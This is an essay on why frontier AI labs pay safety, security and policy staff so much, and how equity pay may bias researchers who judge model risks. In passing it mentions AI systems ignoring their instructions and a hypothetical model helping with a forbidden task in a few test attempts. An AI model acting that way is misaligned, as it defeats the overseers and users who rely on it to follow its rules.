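The largest known offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025, when it was staffing a new Superintelligence Lab. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. By comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Meta disputed parts of this. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that $100 million was some new hires' total compensation, not a signing bonus. He also said the premium was for "a small number of leadership roles", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Wired, as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, reported packages of up to $300 million over four years and at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. The first year's shares vested immediately, so the difference between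 a bonus and a salary was mostly one of wording for the people who accepted. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* notes that Meta also compensated recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving their old employers. The highest reported figure, which Meta says is wrong, is $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who at first turned the offer down.

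Competition for famous researchers continued in 2026. Within 48 hours in June, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left it for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the fall to news of the departures, but stock markets around the world were falling around the same time, so the departures may account for only part of it.

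The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce huge differences in pay. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (May 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, applies his idea to the labs. The effect occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute for the best. Actors meet both conditions, and an American actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who meet neither condition, the ratio is 1.4.

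Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both conditions too. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones, because labs have limited computing power and can test only some of their ideas. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they all find the same two. If the third insight is worth $50 million to the lab (an illustrative figure, not Epoch AI's), the superstar is worth $50 million more than a colleague who is two-thirds as good.

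The example depends heavily on assuming that the very good researchers all find the same two insights. If each instead had an independent 20% chance of learning something from any given experiment, and the superstar had a 30% chance, two very good researchers would get insights from 3.6 of ten experiments on average, against the superstar's three, and the lab should hire the pair. The real overlap is probably somewhere between these two cases. Epoch AI acknowledges a related problem in a footnote, which is that another superstar adds little to a lab that already has many.

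Racing makes the effect stronger. If labs are competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, a small improvement in the chance of winning justifies enormous pay. Someone who adds a hundredth of a percentage point to a lab's chance of winning $10 trillion is worth $1 billion to it. The benefit to society could be far smaller, since the lab may only be taking the prize from a rival. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders who spend huge sums to be slightly faster. The Chinese essayist 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, similarly argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, and that the premium goes to people who work on whichever problem is currently holding everyone up. On that theory, safety researchers would get the largest sums if safety problems became the main obstacle to releasing models.

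Epoch AI acknowledges limits to its evidence. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, and the available tests use small, isolated tasks. Top researchers also manage teams and know secrets, which would raise their pay even without a superstar effect. Labs may also overestimate how much researcher quality matters. The salary figures are rough estimates, and those for superstars come from news reports.

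The superstar effect explains little directly about pay bands of $350,000 to $500,000. Epoch AI estimates that most frontier-lab researchers earn around a million dollars a year in total, less than a tenth of what the stars earn. Anthropic hires many people for these jobs at fixed levels and asks alignment candidates for only some familiarity with safety research, which isn't how a company recruits irreplaceable people. Pay for stars could still raise ordinary pay by changing what everyone else expects, as it apparently did at the Chinese dinner table.

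The cost of computing better explains why labs can afford such bands for ordinary researchers. A researcher who earns $425,000 and runs experiments that use $5 million of computing power a year would save $500,000, more than their salary, by choosing those experiments 10% better. These numbers are also invented. The argument applies to any competent researcher with a large computing budget, in safety or capabilities, not only to superstars. It also implies that salaries depend on how much money goes into computing. Seerning expects pay to come under pressure if the big cloud companies, which plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, run short of cash. Safety researchers' pay would then fall along with everyone else's, even if the models had become more dangerous.

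### Stress, regulators, secrets and rent

Another explanation is that labs pay extra to compensate for stress and blame. Quartz reports that OpenAI's head of preparedness has to guard against "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, so the head could take the blame for a launch that someone else approved. At least two people have held and left the job since 2023, and one of them now runs recruiting.

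The adverts don't show that the people most exposed to blame earn more than equally skilled colleagues who are unknown outside the company, as they would if blame drove pay. Some of Anthropic's research engineers can earn far more than OpenAI's head of preparedness. The analysts who deal with attempts to get help with nuclear weapons or explosives, surely one of the more stressful jobs, earn less than $300,000. Stress may well add something to the pay for the preparedness post, but it can't explain the general pattern.

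Regulators and customers might also push up pay by demanding proof that models are safe. Thinknum argues that governments and large companies will increasingly require such proof before they approve or buy AI products, and that OpenAI pays safety staff accordingly. Customers do seem nervous about AI. Rogelberg reports that the data company AlphaSense found 418 companies worth at least $1 billion that mentioned reputational harm from AI in their regulatory filings in the first eleven months of 2025.

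If this explanation is right, safety pay should jump when a new law or a large customer requires evidence, while capabilities pay should not. People who test models and write reports for outsiders should gain more than people doing basic research. Anthropic's alignment band did rise in 2026, but its capabilities bands may have risen too. The effect on salaries may also be small. If capabilities researchers can switch to safety work fairly easily, a lab can hire more safety staff at roughly the going rate, and the extra demand will mainly add jobs.

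The need to protect trade secrets is a more serious rival to the market account, at least for experienced staff. Researchers remember the results of expensive experiments, including the failures. In China, people call this knowledge a "recipe", and according to 智能涌现 some candidates reveal parts of it in job interviews with competitors. One headhunter there thinks only about 200 people in the country could lead the training of a very large model. *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) lists large retention bonuses and noncompete agreements among the labs' defences. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so money is the main defence there.

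If labs were paying for secrets, pay would depend on what a person had seen. Someone arriving from a rival lab would get much more than an equally able person from a university, and the premium would fade as the secrets went out of date. Existing staff would receive most of it, probably as shares that take years to vest. The Meta packages fit this pattern quite well, but Anthropic's pay band for alignment staff doesn't, because it is open to people who have never worked at a frontier lab and so have no secrets to bring.

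High rents in San Francisco probably raise technology salaries in California a little, but they can't explain why one employee in an office earns twice as much as another. The cost of living is also the easiest explanation to test, because it implies that the same job should pay less in cheaper cities. OpenAI posts one band for jobs in several places. *Cybersecurity Landscape Analyst* (2026) lists $178,200 to $320,000 for both San Francisco and Washington, and *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* lists $162,400 to $225,000 for those two cities, Seattle and New York. Offers within a band can still differ by place, and the company lists "market location" among the factors that affect them, which suggests a comparison with what local employers pay rather than with local rents. Seattle, the best paid of the OpenAI locations that Thinknum compared, is cheaper to live in than San Francisco.

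### Why staff who cannot build models still earn over $200,000

Most policy staff and many security staff couldn't take a capabilities job, so capabilities researchers' pay shouldn't affect theirs. They could instead work in law, lobbying, intelligence or corporate security.

The shortage of security staff is fairly well documented. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign governments could put pressure on employees after they join. In October 2026, an OpenAI engineer was arrested,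 accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room.

Labs can't quickly train their own counterintelligence staff. An OpenAI advert for a security manager in Washington asks for active Top Secret eligibility, access to a further category of restricted intelligence, and a current polygraph test. Only the government can grant a clearance, and experience of catching spies comes mostly from working for it. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, as saying that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". His firm benefits from that impression. Ma also describes the 33 counterintelligence jobs that Revelio Labs counted at Anthropic in 2026 as hires rather than openings, so the shortage hasn't stopped the company from recruiting.

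The labs compete for these people with banks and other technology companies as well as government agencies, so a government salary doesn't set their pay. Suppose an investigator earns $170,000 at an agency and a bank offers her $260,000. A lab that offers $200,000 will lose her to the bank. Among technology companies, Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was looking for an intelligence officer in Taiwan. According to Huxiu's coverage of the labs' adverts, people can acquire these skills almost only in intelligence and law enforcement, so companies have to hire from there, which pushes up pay.

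Evidence on policy staff is thinner, but the reasoning is similar. The largest American law firms have paid newly qualified lawyers about $225,000 in base salary since late 2023, and more experienced ones considerably more. A lawyer who has spent several years drafting technology bills for a congressional committee could probably earn at least that at a firm, or work for a lobbying company whose clients want the lawyer's contacts. OpenAI's average of $262,500 for its Washington jobs is what one would expect from an employer competing for such people.

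If these are separate markets, their pay should rise at different rates. A rough comparison of two jobs at Anthropic supports this. The midpoint of the pay band for insider-risk investigators rose by about 11% between February 2025 and 2026, from $247,500 to $275,000, while the midpoint for alignment researchers rose by 30% in the first half of 2026. But the minimum rose by about 11% for both jobs, and some of the rise at the top of the alignment band may come from hiring at more levels. The timing still favours separate markets, since the alignment increases took about five months.

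### From $200,000 to $400,000

The security adverts help show what raises a job's pay, because similar-sounding jobs at the same two companies require very different skills. The pay bands below come from adverts already discussed and from Inference Jobs' *Intelligence & Investigations Jobs*, a jobs page that covers both labs. The last row, which Fore reported, is an ordinary engineering job for comparison.

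| Job | Lab | Base salary | Engineering job? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective intelligence and threat analyst | OpenAI | $162,400–225,000 | No | OpenAI |
| Protective intelligence analyst | Anthropic | $175,000–220,000 | No | Inference Jobs |
| Cybersecurity landscape analyst | OpenAI | $178,200–320,000 | No | OpenAI |
| Insider-risk investigator | Anthropic | $245,000–305,000 | Partly | Inference Jobs |
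| Technical threat investigator | OpenAI | $230,000–385,000 | Yes | Inference Jobs |
| Threat-intelligence engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 | Yes | Huxiu |
| Staff software engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 | Yes | Fore |

Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineers have the same pay band as its staff software engineers, so Anthropic seems to pay them for their ability to write software. They are hired for their knowledge of hacking groups, but it doesn't visibly raise their pay band. Protective intelligence analysts, at the other end of the table, assess threats of violence against staff, which is closer to the work of police forces and private security firms. Some of them start below $200,000.

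OpenAI's senior global security investigator role is the main exception. It pays up to $500,000, though it doesn't involve building models or products. The copy of OpenAI's advert on Inference Jobs labels the salary "Multiple Ranges", so the top figure may apply only to the most senior level or to particular locations.

The ability to get a well-paid engineering or research job elsewhere explains most of the difference between the $200,000 bands and the $400,000 ones, and seniority explains much of the rest. The rarity of a skill matters less. Far fewer people understand nuclear weapons than can write good software, yet Anthropic offers its nuclear and radiological analysts less than its software engineers. Few employers need weapons experts except governments and their contractors, which don't compete with Meta on pay.

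## The view that high pay brings safety work the experts it needs

Safety may benefit even if labs pay safety researchers only the going rate. A lab that offered much less would still attract people who care enough about the work to accept the cut, but it would lose researchers who are interested in safety and also want a normal salary for their skills. Supporters of high pay think there are many researchers in this second group, including some of the best.

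### The argument for equal pay

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, comes close to stating this case. After he explained the move in an essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking Anthropic's shares. Carlsmith replied on the forum LessWrong that if labs paid safety staff substantially less than other staff, safety jobs would become less attractive relative to capabilities jobs, especially to people who are "somewhat interested in safety" but also care a lot about money. He thought many strong AI researchers might fit that description.

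The argument starts from a shortage of skills. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that safety organisations have too few senior people who can supervise junior ones, so they turn away promising beginners. The remedies MATS highlights include better evaluation of mentors and access to production code, but not higher pay.

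Most people with the right skills also work on something else. Anthropic's new Residency recruits professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety, and it doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic reasons that AI research increasingly depends on judging which problems are worth working on, and that senior people in other fields can often do this already. Residents stay for six weeks to six months, at a yearly rate of $350,000 to $500,000. A successful founder with only a mild interest in safety might not come for the $200,000 yearly rate that Anthropic pays its fellows.

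Some of the work also has to happen inside a lab. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists what safety researchers may get only there, including stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. People who write a lab's safety procedures can also talk to the staff who will have to follow them. Not all safety research has to be done inside a lab, since Anthropic's own fellows mostly use publicly available models.

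Pay parity means that a lab pays safety and capabilities researchers with similar skills the same. The two salaries in the earlier formula then cancel out, and a researcher who could do either job chooses safety whenever

*V*(safety) ≥ *V*(capabilities).

Even a slight preference for safety is enough, because acting on it costs nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers could do either job and that capabilities work pays $425,000. Ten of them would give up $200,000 or more a year to work on safety. Another forty also prefer safety, but the most they would give up is spread evenly between nothing and $200,000. The remaining fifty prefer capabilities work. A lab that pays its safety researchers $225,000 can hire ten people. At $325,000 it can hire thirty, and at $425,000 it can hire fifty. Above $425,000, it starts to attract people who prefer capabilities work, so the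 argument supports paying safety researchers as much as capabilities researchers, but not more.

High pay also doesn't have to include shares. Carlsmith mentions that labs could pay safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay comparable to that of other staff. They would then lose no money if they advised against a profitable release and the share price fell.

### What an employer says about hiring

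Carlsmith was discussing a hypothetical policy, not candidates he had seen turn down a job. Beth Barnes, who hires safety researchers, says the main limit is talent, not money. She left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays an interview with Business Insider, reports that METR has 35 staff and would like many times more. METR can raise the funds but still struggles to fill posts that pay up to $503,000.

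Barnes's account may be consistent with the view that pay limits hiring. She means that METR has enough money to hire more people at the salaries it offers, which leaves open whether higher offers would attract more of them. METR's top salary is about the same as the top of Anthropic's June band for alignment researchers, and Anthropic adds shares. METR also acts as if higher pay helps, since it advertises its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role at a base of $250,000 to $450,000 and says it would consider "paying much higher" for exceptional researchers.

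80,000 Hours says that public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute are at a disadvantage in hiring because they can't pay as much as AI companies.

### 80,000 Hours' advice on joining a lab

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, recommends some lab jobs, mostly because of the work rather than the pay. Its review of the question draws on three surveys of people it considers experts.

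For the first survey, 80,000 Hours approached 22 people it thought were especially well informed and knew to disagree with one another. It asked them whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their full answers, lightly edited. One expert thought capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything. Another thought people in effective altruism worry too much about it, because a single engineer usually makes little difference. The review describes the other two surveys only as follow-ups.

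The experts weren't asked about pay, but two of their answers are relevant to how much pay parity could achieve. One argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has twice the impact, because they speed up safety research and slow down capabilities. Another noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only about a six-thousandth to the field. On that estimate, a lab that attracts a researcher away from capabilities work gains a safety researcher but hardly slows capabilities progress. The first expert would reply that a few top people account for much of that progress.

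80,000 Hours thinks safety, security and governance jobs at a lab can reduce risk even if the company does harm overall. It adds that a responsible company could set an example for others, share its safety research and warn the public of dangers. Its other advantages of joining a lab include learning a great deal about AI, making useful contacts, high pay and prestige.

The main argument against working at a lab is that most lab jobs speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave less time to make them safe. Employees may also come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. Later employers that value independence may worry about the shares they hold, and some people stay longer than they think they should because the pay is good.

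80,000 Hours thinks a lab job is the best option for some of its readers and extremely harmful for others. It favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, and recommends avoiding most others unless you trust the company's leaders a great deal. It also advises anyone who joins to keep friends outside the company and be financially able to quit.

In the original version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It revised the review substantially in August 2024, after OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman and several senior safety staff left. The new version says that the "overwhelming majority" of lab jobs probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. The revision also added high pay to the summary as an advantage, and added as a disadvantage that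 financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks.

80,000 Hours has made only small changes to its advice since then, so the advice predates the 2026 pay bands and Anthropic's listing. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

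Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought his background suited this work and that it might be the best way for him to help. He also wanted to see first-hand the companies he had written about, and to work with people who might put his ideas about alignment into practice.

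He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He didn't think the question was decisive, because a person can do good work at a harmful organisation.

He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try. He also conceded the objection to his own job that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, however well written. He accepted that Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem.

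In the essay, Carlsmith discussed money as a risk, not as a reason to join. He planned to live so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". In his LessWrong reply, he said the shares were worth enough that he wouldn't turn them down casually. He mentioned being able to give money away, but also security, freedom to choose later work and helping his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if that seemed right.

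Carlsmith isn't the kind of recruit the parity argument is mainly about, because he had worked on AI risk for years and might well have joined for less money. His account is better evidence that even a committed person can care about pay, which makes it easier to believe that less committed people do.

High pay could also help safety through donations. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company matches donations by relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations by later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with shares worth $1 million donated half of them, the charity would receive $2 million. Carlsmith thought many people in effective altruism should be glad that Anthropic's staff hadn't refused their shares, depending on how much the staff eventually give and to whom.

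### Using recruits to change rival labs

Dario Amodei thinks competition for staff can improve safety at other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, which he calls X, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He has done this for years. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, quotes him at a 2024 conference, where he said that he told recruits to send the rival a document listing their reasons, and that after five of these the rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

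Suppose, again with invented figures, that X is publishing the results of safety tests, and that a researcher values working for a company that does this at $40,000 a year. A rival that doesn't publish must offer her $40,000 more. If it wants to hire fifty people like her, not publishing adds $2 million a year to its salary bill, and it should start publishing if that would cost less. The recruits' explanations matter because the rival might otherwise assume that they left for money. But a company that would lose $500 million by delaying a model for further tests would rather pay the $2 million, so this pressure works best on practices that are cheap to adopt.

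It also works better when the labs pay about the same. If Anthropic paid far less, few candidates who preferred it because of X could afford to join, and if it paid far more, rivals could blame salaries for the candidates they lost.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't name a company or practice that changed as he describes. 80,000 Hours offers a possible example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within a year, apparently under its influence. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, suggests that some of the similarity may instead come from large labs responding separately to the same pressure from regulators. Even if Anthropic did influence the other two, they could have learned about its policy by reading it rather than from recruiters who had lost candidates.

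Amodei says Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### What has to be true

The case for parity depends most on how many able researchers, like the forty in the invented example, prefer safety work but wouldn't take a large pay cut for it. Experiments that vary the pay offered to applicants can help estimate that number. If nearly everyone who prefers safety work would accept half the salary, parity mostly gives more money to people who would have come anyway.

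For higher pay to increase the number of experts in safety work, labs must also create more safety jobs when more good people want them. A lab that has decided to employ fifty safety researchers will still have fifty after it raises their pay. It may get better ones, but only if skill matters more to the results than the commitment of people who would have worked for less.

The effect on capabilities work depends on how easily labs can replace a researcher who switches to safety. 80,000 Hours thinks replacing them is hard, because companies that could easily find more talent wouldn't pay so much or hire so fast. Pay parity inside labs is also less useful if researchers elsewhere could do the same work with public models. Amodei's argument also requires that rival labs adopt safety practices because they are losing recruits, and wouldn't have adopted them anyway to satisfy regulators or customers.

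## The view that high pay weakens commitment and independence

Labs that pay safety researchers as much as capabilities researchers attract people who wouldn't have come for much less, and critics of high pay argue that these people care less about the mission. Critics also argue that shares give safety staff a stake in launches they are supposed to judge, and that wealth tied to one employer makes it expensive to object or leave. Any of these claims could be true without the others. A researcher who would work for nothing still has a conflict of interest if she owns shares, and someone who came only for the money may readily leave for a better offer.

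### Joining for the money

In early August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about new staff coming for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Both articles appeared in Axios, and each relies on one unnamed source, who may be the same person. Fore, writing a day after Mills, describes a slightly different worry, that such high pay could make it harder to keep committed employees. Neither Axios article attributes that worry to Amodei. Anthropic seems to care about motives, since its interviewers ask some candidates how they would feel if a safety decision made the shares worthless.

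According to The Next Web, the engineer Gergely Orosz found the complaint strange because Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. But if the market sets pay, Anthropic could need high salaries to hire anyone good and still dislike how those salaries affect who applies.

Motives matter most where a manager can't easily check the work. A manager can fairly easily see whether an engineer's code runs. But if a red-teamer spends a month attacking a model and reports nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or the red-teamer may have stopped too early. The lab depends on that person wanting to find the problem. High pay could attract people who do only what their manager can measure, though a well-paid professional may also be thorough out of pride or to protect their reputation.

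Anthropic's listing may have made it less attractive to people who mainly want to get rich. Axios reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. New hires at Anthropic now get shares at a public market price, so they can't gain from a jump in value at the listing. If Anthropic did attract such people, they probably joined in the year or two before November 2026.

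Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" in which labs compete on safety, and that "we remain true to our vision". The reply doesn't address whether newer staff share the company's aims.

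Growth alone could produce the change that these people describe. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 300 employees, 240 of whom joined mainly because of safety, and then hires 5,000 more, 1,000 of whom join for the same reason. The share of committed employees falls from 80% to 23%, even though their number rises from 240 to 1,240. The lab may do much more safety research than before while its meetings feel much less concerned with safety. Many of the new hires would be salespeople and accountants, whom no lab recruits mainly from the safety community, whatever it pays.

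### What a delay costs a shareholder

The argument about equity applies whatever motives staff had for joining. Two years before Anthropic's listing, Scholl pointed out in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) that labs paid nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who judge whether new models are safe. That equity would probably lose value if the lab stopped releasing models, so these evaluators would lose money by raising an alarm.

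Take a safety researcher with a salary of $450,000 and $4 million in vested shares that she hasn't sold. She finds a worrying test result and can recommend that the lab delay its next model. If the delay would cut the share price by 10%, it would cost her

10% × $4,000,000 = $400,000,

or almost eleven months' salary before tax. The average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price, as Fore reported, and a 10% fall would cost that person over $4 million, about nine years of the researcher's salary.

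Her influence on the decision matters as much as the size of her holding. If her recommendation raises the chance of a delay by 5 percentage points, its expected cost to her is only $20,000. The person who makes the final decision bears the full loss, and usually owns more shares. The fall may also be temporary, and she loses nothing if the model comes out three months later and the price recovers before she sells. Anthropic's share price rose by about 19%, to around $105, between the close of its third day of trading and 30 November, so employees are used to larger swings than the one in this example.

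High pay is more likely to sway researchers in borderline cases than to make them knowingly hide a dangerous result, which few people would do for $400,000. Suppose a model helped with a forbidden task in 3 of 200 attempts, and a researcher must decide whether that justifies two more months of tests. No rule settles the question, and reasonable people could disagree. Owning shares in the lab could bias many such decisions slightly in the same direction without anyone feeling dishonest.

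Carlsmith raised this concern in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* but still accepted Anthropic's shares. When Scholl later questioned him about it, he separated two dangers. One is that shares bias what a person believes about the risks. The other is that a person sees the risks correctly, but the best decision for a shareholder isn't the best one for the world.

Another Anthropic employee, who also owns shares, said in the same discussion that the money barely affected their decisions. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about their shares at the time. They thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more, and that even living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco has perhaps ten times the effect. Someone objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee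 conceded that outsiders had little reason to take their word for it. If the employee is right about friends and colleagues, a lab could remove the shares and most of the bias would remain.

Anthropic's leaders, who own far more than the researcher, say they have chosen safety over money. Amodei says the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and that it would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. As examples, Mills says that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology without restrictions, which lost it government contracts, and that it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Mills adds that these choices may not have cost money overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app became the most downloaded in the American app store.

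### When shareholders lose from a disaster too

Defenders of shares reply that a disaster would also hurt the people who own the company, so safety staff with shares have a reason to prevent one. Suppose a delay costs a fraction *d* of the share price and removes the risk completely, while launching now carries a probability *p* of a disaster that would destroy a fraction *L* of the price. A researcher who thinks only of her shares prefers the delay if

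*p* × *L* > *d*.

The reply holds when most of the harm would fall on the company. If a security flaw had a 30% chance of letting a rival copy the model, and a copy would halve the share price, the expected loss from launching would be 15%. That is more than the 10% cost of the delay, so the researcher would have a financial reason, as a shareholder, to insist on fixing the flaw first. Security staff are often in this position because their job is to protect things the company owns.

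It fails when the harm falls mainly on other people. Suppose instead that the launch has a 3% chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt the lab and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The researcher's expected loss from launching is 3% of $4 million, or $120,000, while the delay would cost her $400,000. For the whole company, which Fore valued at $1.35 trillion, launching costs shareholders an expected $40 billion and delaying costs them $135 billion. Shareholders would therefore want to launch, even though the expected damage to outsiders is $300 billion and the public would want to wait. The two differ because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If delaying costs 10% of that value, shareholders do better by waiting only when the chance of an accident that bankrupts the company is above 10%.

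Human extinction is a special case. The researcher would die whether or not she owned shares, so the shares hardly add to her reasons for caution. They still give her a reason to launch, since a delay would cost her money.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the prospectus mostly concerns harm to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The imbalance is unsurprising in a document for people deciding whether to buy shares, and it fairly reflects what they would have reason to worry about as shareholders.

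Policy staff may have the sharpest conflict of interest. A law that made labs pay for the damage their models do to outsiders would bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's by giving them a much stronger reason to prevent accidents. It would also probably lower the share price, so a policy manager with $4 million in shares would have a financial reason to oppose it.

### The cost of objecting or leaving

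A researcher who judges a model honestly may still keep quiet about the result to protect her pay. Suppose she has $1.5 million in unvested shares. If she resigns, she forfeits them, even if nobody outside the company learns why she left and the share price never moves. She may also fear losing them if she stays and objects so often that she is dismissed. A lab that paid only in cash could still have some of this hold over her if she depended on her salary. Carlsmith lists reliance on a salary as a danger alongside equity.

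An employee normally keeps her vested shares when she leaves, and once she sells them she may be able to live without a job. Staff with a few million dollars are among those who can best afford to resign on principle, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did over safety in September 2026, whatever his own finances were. But wealthy people don't always feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

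Former employees who keep their shares still have a conflict of interest, because warning the public about a model may lower the shares' value. Those who can't sell yet are in the same position as colleagues who stayed, except that they have lost their unvested shares.

### Changing how labs pay safety staff

Proposals to reduce the conflict mostly change what the researcher owns. The table shows how much she would lose from a 10% fall in her employer's share price if she held the $4 million in different ways. The hypothetical fund keeps 2% of its money in her employer, and its other holdings don't change in value.

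| How she holds the $4 million | Her own loss |
|---|---|
| Employer's shares | $400,000 |
| Employer's shares, half of them irrevocably promised to charity | $200,000 |
| Broad share fund | $8,000 |
| Cash | $0 |

Scholl's remedy is to pay staff in cash instead of shares, which a lab could afford if it did so only for the people who judge risks. Paying 100 of them $500,000 a year each in cash instead of shares would take an extra $50 million a year in cash, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on staff at its third-quarter rate. The lab would have to decide which jobs qualify and change how it pays staff who move in or out of them.

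Another objection to paying evaluators in cash is that shares make their warnings more believable. When an evaluator asks colleagues to accept a delay that will cost her $400,000 too, they can see that she means it. If she had only cash, they might regard her as an outsider spending their money. Colleagues may well react this way, but a lab that decides whether to launch partly by how much the evaluator stands to lose is deciding badly. The argument is also weak outside the company, where the public can't easily tell what is in an employee's financial interest. A more serious limit of paying evaluators in cash is that executives usually make the final decision and would still own their shares.

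A broad fund removes nearly all of the conflict of interest over a single launch, but less of the conflict over decisions that affect the whole industry. If 30% of the fund were in AI companies and a new safety law cut their value by 10%, the researcher would lose $120,000. Carlsmith already held shares in other listed companies that tend to rise and fall with AI, and he noted that they raise a weaker version of the same concern. A fund for policy staff would need to exclude such companies.

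Anthropic has gone furthest with pledges, since it matches employees' donations of shares. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the sums are large enough to appear in the accounts, as a non-cash expense that the company reported to prospective investors. The employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their equity. Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80% of his wealth, according to Mills. His fortune is above $25 billion, so he would still keep more than $5 billion.

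A pledge reduces the selfish side of the conflict but may increase the altruistic side. If the researcher promises half of her $4 million and qualifies for Anthropic's three-to-one match, her charities can expect $8 million. A 10% fall would then cost her $200,000 and the charities $800,000, assuming the match also moves with the share price. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, she has $1 million at stake instead of $400,000. She might also find it easier to justify a launch, because the money would go to a good cause.

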